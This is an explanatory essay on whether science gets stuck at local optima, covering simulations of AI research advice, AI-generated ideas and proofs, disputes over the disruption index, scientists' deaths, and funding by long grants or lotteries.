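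Hao and colleagues warn that this concentration could leave science "fixed on local maxima of scientific explanation and prediction". They found that AI papers score lower on disruption, a measure that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the work it built on. But across 252 subfields, a subfield's breadth had almost no correlation with either citations or disruption. They conclude that variety doesn't hold a subfield back, but the result also gives no sign that narrowness does. They acknowledge that concentrating on fewer questions can help researchers replicate results and reach practical solutions.

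Their remedy is to use AI to collect new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page about the project, calls for systems "tuned to surprise" that extend what scientists can observe and test.

### A simulation of AI advice

In 2024, before these results, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could make science more uniform by producing scientific *monocultures*. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favour the methods and questions that suit AI, while in a monoculture of knowers, science loses the variety of standpoints that different people bring to it. They also described an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are considering every possibility when they are considering only those their tools can handle.

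In August 2026, Fazelpour and colleagues tested part of this warning with a simulation based on the NK model, in which the value of one choice depends on others. A community of 100 research teams faces 20 yes-or-no choices, and AI can advise on ten of them. In a drug project, for example, AI might help predict a molecule's properties but not help judge whether patients will take the drug as prescribed.

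Each team can explore only some of the choices by itself (ten in the main runs). In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking at its contacts' work and copying the best approach if it is an improvement. Otherwise it either asks the AI for advice or changes one of its own choices at random. It keeps any change that helps. Fazelpour and colleagues tested three designs of advice, ran each set of conditions 1,000 times, and compared the results with those of communities without AI.

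| Design | What a team receives | Effect on final results |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The ten choices made by the best team in the community | Helps if the problem splits into separate parts and teams don't ask too often |
| Randomised | The ten choices made by a team picked at random from the top tenth | Helps only if the problem splits, but frequent use does less harm |
| Personalised | The one change among the ten that would help this team most | Helps under a much wider range of conditions |

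In the main runs, each choice's contribution depends on ten choices, including itself. The problem splits completely in two if all ten are in the same half, either the half that AI can advise on or the half it can't. Uniform advice reliably helped when at least eight of the ten were in the same half. With seven or fewer, it made little difference at best, and frequent use did harm.

Uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by about 25% on average. The reduction was larger when the problem split cleanly into parts and the advice was most useful, because teams were agreeing on a good approach. A loss of variety is therefore not always a sign of damage.

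The three-choice field described earlier shows both ways uniform advice can do harm. Suppose AI can advise on the instrument and the theory, but not on the length of the experiments. If the best team so far is at 000, the AI tells a team at 110 to copy the best team's instrument and theory. The team gains slightly by moving to 000 but gives up its chance to reach 111, as the researcher at 110 did earlier when everyone shared results. This is *premature convergence*, which also occurred in Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

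Now suppose the best team has reached 111. The AI tells a team at 000 to adopt the new instrument and theory. Because the team still runs short experiments, this would take it to 110, which is worth less than 000. The team rejects the advice and loses a round it could have used to explore. If this happens often, teams discover fewer approaches, and their contacts have less to learn from. Fazelpour and colleagues call this an *opportunity cost*.

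Randomising the advice reduces premature convergence because teams no longer all copy the same leader. It doesn't solve the second problem, since another team's methods may suit the recipient just as badly. Personalised advice addresses both problems. In the example, it would not move the team from 110, because giving up either the instrument or the theory would make the team's position worse. The team could then find 111 by itself.

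The long-term benefits of uniform advice also depended on the breadth of teams' own expertise. The advice brought large early gains whether teams could explore five choices or 15. By the end, communities of teams with narrower expertise were still slightly ahead of similar communities without AI, but those with broader expertise had often fallen behind. A field with capable researchers may therefore have more to lose from uniform advice, even if it helps at first.

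Personalised advice worked better when teams spent more of their own effort on the choices that AI couldn't advise on. This mattered most when the problem split into two completely separate halves, because progress on one then gave no information about the other. A laboratory that adopts such a tool may therefore need to move people from work the tool already does to fieldwork or patient studies.

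The result for personalised advice depends on generous assumptions. The simulated AI has complete information about a team's methods and the exact effect of each change it considers. In practice, methods include habits that nobody has written down, and predictions can be wrong. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes gave random advice, and it did only slightly worse. But in all versions, teams can immediately tell whether a suggestion helps, so they lose only one round to bad advice, while a real team might follow it for years. The simulation also leaves out competition to be first, unequal access to AI and the risk that personalised advice will match what people already believe.

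It is still unclear how uniform AI advice is in practice. Researchers who describe their project to a chatbot get advice that is at least partly tailored to them. But switching to another company's model may add less variety than it seems to. Castellacci and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared leading models from four companies and found correlations above 0.8 between their errors in chemistry and physics, which it attributed to shared training data. Castellacci and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which researchers publish work shaped by AI and companies then train new models on it.

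### Can a system trained on existing science leave its path?

Mabrok raises this as a problem for his own hope that AI will help science out of its local optimum. An AI system learns from what scientists have written, and on his account they wrote it from inside the valley where science is stuck. Its outputs should therefore cluster around existing frameworks. He calls this the *bootstrap paradox* and gives five reasons for thinking that AI may escape it:

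- The literature includes abandoned ideas, such as Clifford's algebra, and AI could match them with current problems.
- It also records failures and anomalies, which might share a pattern that points to a weakness in the framework.
- AI has no career to protect and has not spent years learning one formalism.
- It can manipulate mathematical structures without the meanings that make some steps feel unnatural to people.
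- Researchers could ask it to develop a science from a different starting point, for example chemistry based on electron density instead of bonds.

The first reason is the strongest, because it requires only new combinations of existing ideas. The third is weaker than it looks, because AI systems have no careers but learn from text by people who do, and little of that text covers neglected approaches. A model that learns the equations of a neglected approach may also learn the field's low opinion of it.

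Mabrok also warns that AI could become the most powerful mechanism of lock-in ever created. If it mainly speeds up work within existing frameworks, those frameworks become more productive and researchers give up more by leaving them. In the three-choice field, suppose AI raised only the worth of 000, from 0.60 to 0.80. The field would be better off immediately, but the gain from reaching 111 would shrink from 0.30 to 0.10, and the first step towards it would mean a loss of at least 0.30 instead of 0.10. To avoid lock-in, Mabrok wants developers to build some systems specifically to search for forgotten methods, translate results between formalisms and challenge the assumptions behind research proposals.

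Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested what AI systems propose when asked for new ideas. They gave small groups of related papers from 155 research areas to five AI research systems, running on five language models. The instructions called for novelty, and one set of instructions called for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The systems produced 219,655 usable ideas.

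Within each area, the ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. They also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work citing those papers did. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. This fits Mabrok's hope that AI can connect known problems with tools from elsewhere, but gives less support to the hope that it will ask different questions.

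The study's design probably exaggerates the contrast. Each idea had to build on five related papers, and an idea that combines five papers is likely to fall between them. A human paper counted as later work if it cited just one of the five, perhaps only in passing. The 10.5% figure may not be low either, since most human papers also address known questions. Four of the five language models were fairly small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, produced an even narrower range of ideas. Its ideas did resemble human papers that had been cited about as often as the later work.

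Tang and Yang also checked how many of the following year's most common keywords appeared in the ideas. The AI systems covered 28.5% of them and the later human papers 36.5%. This is a reasonable test of whether AI can anticipate a field's direction, but a poor test of whether it can change that direction, because even a good idea scores nothing if nobody follows it up within a year.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

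Mathematics provides much stronger evidence of what AI can do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

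Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The analysis therefore doesn't support the idea that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can require more persistence than insight.

One result also contradicted what many specialists expected. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Over several decades, mathematicians reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many thought the lowest possible exponent was 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), Andreas Maier describes an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. If *n* is 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means about a billion steps, compared with three billion for 2.37 and 100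 million for 2.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the bootstrap paradox. The system had learned from a literature in which many experts expected 2, and it still proved them wrong. Training on a field's writings evidently doesn't prevent an AI system from overturning the field's beliefs, at least where it can prove its answer.

But Mabrok's claim is about frameworks, and the result doesn't change the framework. Mathematicians had already defined the exponent and asked for its value, and the proof answers that question by their standards, as the AI proof about the Navier-Stokes equations did. The 32 resolved problems also can't show whether AI chooses good questions, because djbinder's ranking includes only problems that people had already thought worth discussing.

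Solving a hard problem does involve choosing some questions. Anyone who writes a long proof has to decide which intermediate results to try to prove, and may need to invent a concept. These choices are easier to judge because an intermediate result is useful if it helps complete the proof. A new problem has no such test, and its value may depend on what other people later do with it. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, helped create algebraic number theory, which is useful far beyond the original problem.

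Tang and Yang's evidence fits this distinction. AI ideas were less spread out than human papers in every one of their 12 fields except mathematics. But in mathematics, as in the natural sciences, the AI ideas almost always kept the starting papers' questions and changed the methods. Their systems were much weaker than those that produced the proofs, so the result doesn't show what the best systems would do if asked to choose problems.

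Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check a proof. A verified proof is almost the target itself, so AI developers can optimise for it with little risk that the answer will be wrong. The check doesn't measure whether the theorem was worth proving, much as the publication count in Neth's university department didn't measure significance.

Most sciences don't have a test as easy to run as this. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that AI can predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make and test them. They also cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion. They expect fields that can verify results by computer to advance faster than others. Researchers may then move towards questions whose answers computers can check, as many have already moved towards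 questions with plentiful data.

That would be a sensible response to a new tool, but it could still leave too few people working on important questions. To test whether AI can help choose questions, researchers could have AI systems and mathematicians each propose new problems, hide who proposed which, and check after several years which problems had led to useful work on other subjects.

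## Large fields, deaths of leading scientists and funding rules: measured effects

Case histories can't show how often fields get stuck, because people pick them for being striking. Some researchers have instead looked for signs of lock-in across many fields. Most of them count citations, which are available by the million but are another proxy, since a paper can be cited for being famous, convenient or wrong.

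### Does growth freeze a field?

Chu and Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), argue that publishing too many papers can slow a field's progress. Readers who can't keep up fall back on well-known papers and judge new work by how it relates to them. New ideas also keep each other from spreading, which Chu and Evans compare to dropping sand on a pile. A single grain can start an avalanche across the whole pile if the grains fall slowly, but when they fall fast, the small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far.

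They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The table gives their estimates for fields of two sizes.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
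| New papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |
| New papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. Experienced scientists also cited the best-known papers more as their field grew, so newcomers' habits can't fully explain the increase.

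Some of the stability in the first row would arise even if readers in large fields were as open to new ideas as readers in small ones. If a paper's yearly citations vary at random around an average of 16, they typically differ from it by about 4, or 25%. Around an average of 1,600, the typical difference is about 40, or 2.5%, so the order of the top papers changes much less from year to year.

Cause and effect could also be reversed. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe how a small field might try several lines of research, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. A stable core of papers would then be a sign of success. They found that size mattered even after allowing for the passage of time, but they can't rule this explanation out. Progress may also have moved to smaller specialities, whose members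 pay little attention to the 50 best-known papers in the wider subject.

### The disruption index

The last two rows of the table use the *disruption index*, or CD index, which is supposed to show whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. Take all the later papers that cite either the paper or at least one of its references. Let F be the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

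CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The score runs from −1 to 1. *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) gives an example with F = 3, B = 2 and R = 1, for a score of 1/6. The index is based on the idea that people stop citing earlier work once a paper has made it obsolete.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that average disruption scores had fallen steeply since the 1950s. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and their conclusion reached congressional hearings and White House speeches.

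Critics found that the database was missing the references of many papers and patents. If it records no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. About 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original analysis had a score of 1, most of them for this reason. Vincent Holst and colleagues in Brussels checked a random sample and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references, which the database had missed. Such errors were more common in older records. If the true average were zero in two periods, but the database had lost the references of 10% of the older papers and 2% of the newer ones, the measured average would fall from 0.10 to 0.02.

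The critics' 2024 preprint was titled *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. *Nature* published their comment on 12 August 2026 under a weaker title, in which such artefacts only "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, goes further in a statement from VUB, the critics' university. He says that almost the entire decline disappears once they correct the errors, though he adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. His team had submitted the criticism in 2023, and the original paper passed 1,000 citations during the wait of almost three years.

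Park, Leahey and Funk replied in the same journal on the same day. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that they reran the analysis with the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model. They still found a decline, equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. That gap is large only if the index clearly separates prizewinning papers from ordinary ones. The three also object that a fifth of the works in the critics' dataset are non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, many of which really have no references. Holst says his team also reconstructed the original data and got the same result, but Funk says they did it wrongly.

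Reference lists have also grown several times longer in the last half century. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that this automatically lowers scores. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which raises R. In the example above, if R rises from 1 to 20, the score falls from 1/6 to 1/25, even though citations to the paper itself haven't changed.

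Park's team answered this in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) by comparing the real scores with scores from copies of the data with randomly shuffled citations. Shuffling doesn't change the lengths of the reference lists, so a decline caused only by longer lists should appear in the copies too. The real scores still fell after the team adjusted for the shuffled scores and for papers with no recorded references. This answers Petersen well but Holst only partly, because papers missing only some of their references can also score too high.

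The original team also has outside support. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some use the text of patents, the similarity of car models or the sound of Brazilian dance music instead of citations. However, three of the paper's five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk, and many of the studies share the same few databases, so there are far fewer than 105 independent tests. The paper also lists exceptions where disruption rose, such as fetal surgery and AI research after 2014.

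A study of 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020 found that the share with positive disruption scores fell from nearly 50% to under 20%, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If a field used to publish 500 such papers among 10,000 and now publishes 500 among 50,000, their share has dropped from 5% to 1%. Funders may reasonably question the value of the additional 40,000 papers, but the field isn't necessarily stuck.

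The index is also doubtful as a measure of innovation. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reanalysed the data behind a recent *Science* paper that linked disruption to younger scientists. The countries with the highest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), while China had 26.9%. These high shares more likely reflect different citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems than greater innovation. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and 13 co-authors also found that high scores in the social sciences often come from relabelled ideas and missing citations.

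The two teams still disagree about how much of the decline is real. Some of it probably is, since it persists under several kinds of correction, but even a steep fall in the index would be weak evidence of lock-in, because a field that has found the right approach and is developing it will publish mostly consolidating work. The index would also be a poor basis for rewards, because an author can raise a paper's score by leaving out references. Chu and Evans suggest a widely used measure of novelty to help evaluate papers, grant applications and scholars, but people could easily game that measure too.

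### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists rarely die because of how their field is developing, so their deaths are closer to an experiment than citation trends are. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

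Azoulay and colleagues used a program that groups medical papers by subject, not by who cites or works with whom. They identified 3,076 small subfields in which the dead scientists had been active, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

After a leading scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years the rise had offset the fall. Among people who had never worked with the scientist, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but used newer ideas from elsewhere and mostly didn't cite the subfield's own literature.

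In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals, so few could have used those positions to block rivals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to compete with a famous expert. After the deaths, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by about 4% in the others.

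There is more evidence of gatekeeping by the stars' surviving collaborators. After the most eminent stars died, outsiders published about 14% more papers where few of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, with no measurable increase where more had. These are correlations, because collaborators weren't assigned to panels at random, and several similar comparisons in the study weren't statistically significant.

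The study by Azoulay and colleagues establishes that one person's presence can affect which approaches a field tries. Both lock-in and good leadership require something like that influence. The study doesn't show that the newcomers were right and the stars wrong. Azoulay and colleagues say that the new papers didn't necessarily contradict what the subfield believed, and by the disruption index they weren't especially disruptive. Citations can't show who was right, as the thousands of citations to the 5-HTTLPR study demonstrate. A better test would be whether the newcomers' findings replicate more often than the stars' or lead to more treatments.

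The newcomers' total output didn't increase, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The effect was small when the star died at an advanced age. Azoulay and colleagues decline to recommend a policy. They say that gatekeeping might help a young field by keeping its members on shared methods long enough to build on each other's work, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

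### Long grants and tolerance of failure

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chooses people rather than projects, supports them for at least five years and tolerates early failure. Standard NIH grants have shorter review cycles, goals set in advance and renewal rules that penalize failure.

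The study followed 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators and 393 winners of early-career prizes who mostly relied on NIH grants. It weighted the second group to resemble the first, then compared how each group's output changed. Appointment by the institute was associated with 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The investigators' topics also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of work.

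They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. But they published 39% more papers altogether, so the number of flops per paper was roughly the same. The extra flops are therefore weak evidence that they took bigger risks. The increase in great successes is harder to explain by volume, because they had about 40% more of them per paper.

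The study's main weakness is that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute doesn't choose scientists at random. Its committees look for people who are about to do outstanding work, and they may notice promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. Appointment also brings money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the institute's patience.

The counterpart in optimisation is a search that sometimes accepts a worse position. One such method, *simulated annealing*, always accepts an improvement, and accepts a step that loses Δ with probability

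e^(−Δ/*T*),

where *T* is a "temperature" that the programmer gradually lowers. Take the three-choice field described earlier, with 000 worth 0.60 and 111 worth 0.90. With *T* at 0.1 and one random change tried per round, the search has a 24% chance of leaving 000 in any round but only a 2% chance of leaving 111, because every step down from 111 is steep. If it ran forever at that temperature, it would spend about 87% of its time at 111 and 4% at 000.

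A funder who renews a grant only when results have improved is acting like the program with *T* set to zero. A team that leaves 000 by adopting the new instrument drops to 0.50 and loses its money before it can add the new theory. A grant long enough to cover all three changes would get it to 111. Registered reports do something similar for a single study. But the program can look up the value of every position it tries, while a funder sees only the poor results, so a team two steps from a breakthrough may look exactly like one that is failing.

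### Lotteries

Another way out of a local optimum is to make some moves at random. Several funders now choose some of their grants by lottery, though none of the schemes described here relies on chance alone.

The Austrian Science Fund has run a scheme for high-risk research since 2019. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, the fund's board screens anonymous applications for plausibility, an international jury decides which deserve money, and a partly random draw picks the winners. The fund also tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure.

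The British Academy began a similar trial in 2022 with its small grants of about £10,000 for the humanities and social sciences. Experts decide which applications are good enough, and a draw picks the winners from those. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported that award-holders came from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions after a year. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants seemed to accept the outcome more easily.

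At a German foundation for innovation in higher education, applicants submit an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and only those drawn by lottery go on to peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, by Luebber, Krach and colleagues, compares results before and after the foundation adopted this system and estimates that the new system costs less. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the lottery from that of other changes, such as shorter applications or publicity for the new scheme.

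These figures show who applies for funding and who wins it. People with different backgrounds may well propose different research, but the figures don't measure whether the funded projects are more varied or less conventional, which is what matters for escaping a local optimum.

The order of the steps could make a large difference. Suppose a funder has ten grants to award and receives 100 proposals, 20 of them unconventional. Its reviewers consider 40 good enough to fund, including 8 unconventional ones, but among those 40 they always prefer the conventional ones.

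| Method | Unconventional projects funded, on average |
|---|---|
| Reviewers pick the best ten | 0 |
| Reviewers pass 40 proposals, 8 of them unconventional, and a lottery picks ten | 2 |
| A lottery picks 50 proposals, and reviewers pick the best ten of those | Almost 0 |

A lottery at the start saves work and may change who applies, but the same reviewers still make the final choice. If the lottery comes at the end, it helps only the unconventional proposals that those reviewers have already let through.

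A lottery also ignores whatever the reviewers know about which of the passed proposals are more likely to succeed. If the quarter they rank highest would succeed 30% of the time and the rest 20%, ten grants to that quarter would produce three successes on average, while ten grants drawn by lot from all the passed proposals would produce 2.25. If the reviewers can't tell the passed proposals apart, the lottery doesn't reduce the expected number of successes.

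Funders could find out which is true. A lottery creates comparable groups of winners and losers, so funders can fairly test what the money achieves. To compare lotteries with panels, they would also have to randomly assign applications to one method or the other. Stafford (2025) recommends that such experiments measure outcomes including how innovative or conservative the projects are. RoRI's *The experimental research funders handbook* gives practical instructions for running these experiments.

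### Separate groups

Some search programs keep several populations of candidate solutions separate and only occasionally let them exchange their best members. One population can then get stuck at a poor local optimum without pulling the others there. The equivalent in research is a small programme with its own money and reviewers, such as the Canadian programme that supported Hinton's group before neural networks won the ImageNet competition, or the fellowships Smolin proposed for young physicists.

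The study of scientists' deaths gives this idea some indirect support, because the successful newcomers had developed their ideas in other subfields. Specialisation had kept the populations separate without anyone planning it.

But a protected group can also spend decades on an idea that doesn't work, shielded from critics. To get the *transient diversity* that Zollman recommended, a funder would have to decide at the start when the protection ends and what the group must show by then. The evidence for such programmes is also mostly anecdotal. People remember the Canadian programme because it succeeded, but a fair assessment would have to count the programmes that failed.

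### The case for concentrating

All of these remedies take money from approaches that already work. Suppose a field produces one unit of useful results a year, and a funder spends a tenth of one year's budget on an untested approach. The field loses 0.1 units whether or not the new approach succeeds. If the approach turns out to be 20% better and everyone uses it for the next nine years, the field gains 1.8 units, so the experiment is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 5.6%. If an even better approach would replace it after two years, the gain is only 0.4 units, and the chance has to be above 25%.

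Most untested ideas have much worse odds than that. A funder who tried 20 of them, each with a 1% chance of the larger gain, would spend two units to gain 0.36 on average. The leading approach usually leads because it did better when people compared it with others. Concentrating on it also lets researchers share equipment, check each other's results and train students in methods that other laboratories use. Patients and engineers depend on work that scores low on disruption, such as finding the right dose of a drug or making an instrument reliable. In most fields, most of the time, the next grant therefore probably does more good if it goes to the main approach.

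This argument is strong, but it assumes that the leading approach won by making more progress toward the field's goal. Candidate-gene studies, for example, led their field because they produced statistically significant results, and concentrating on them wasted years. The argument also justifies spending only most of the budget on the leading approach, not all of it, because even a small amount set aside for alternatives can go to the most promising neglected idea.

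Funders also cannot leave exploration to individual scientists. Someone who tries an unpopular approach takes most of the risk, since they may publish fewer papers and perhaps lose their job, but the whole field benefits if the approach succeeds. Scientists who look after their own careers will therefore tend to explore less than would be best for everyone, even in a field that is mostly right to concentrate on a few approaches.
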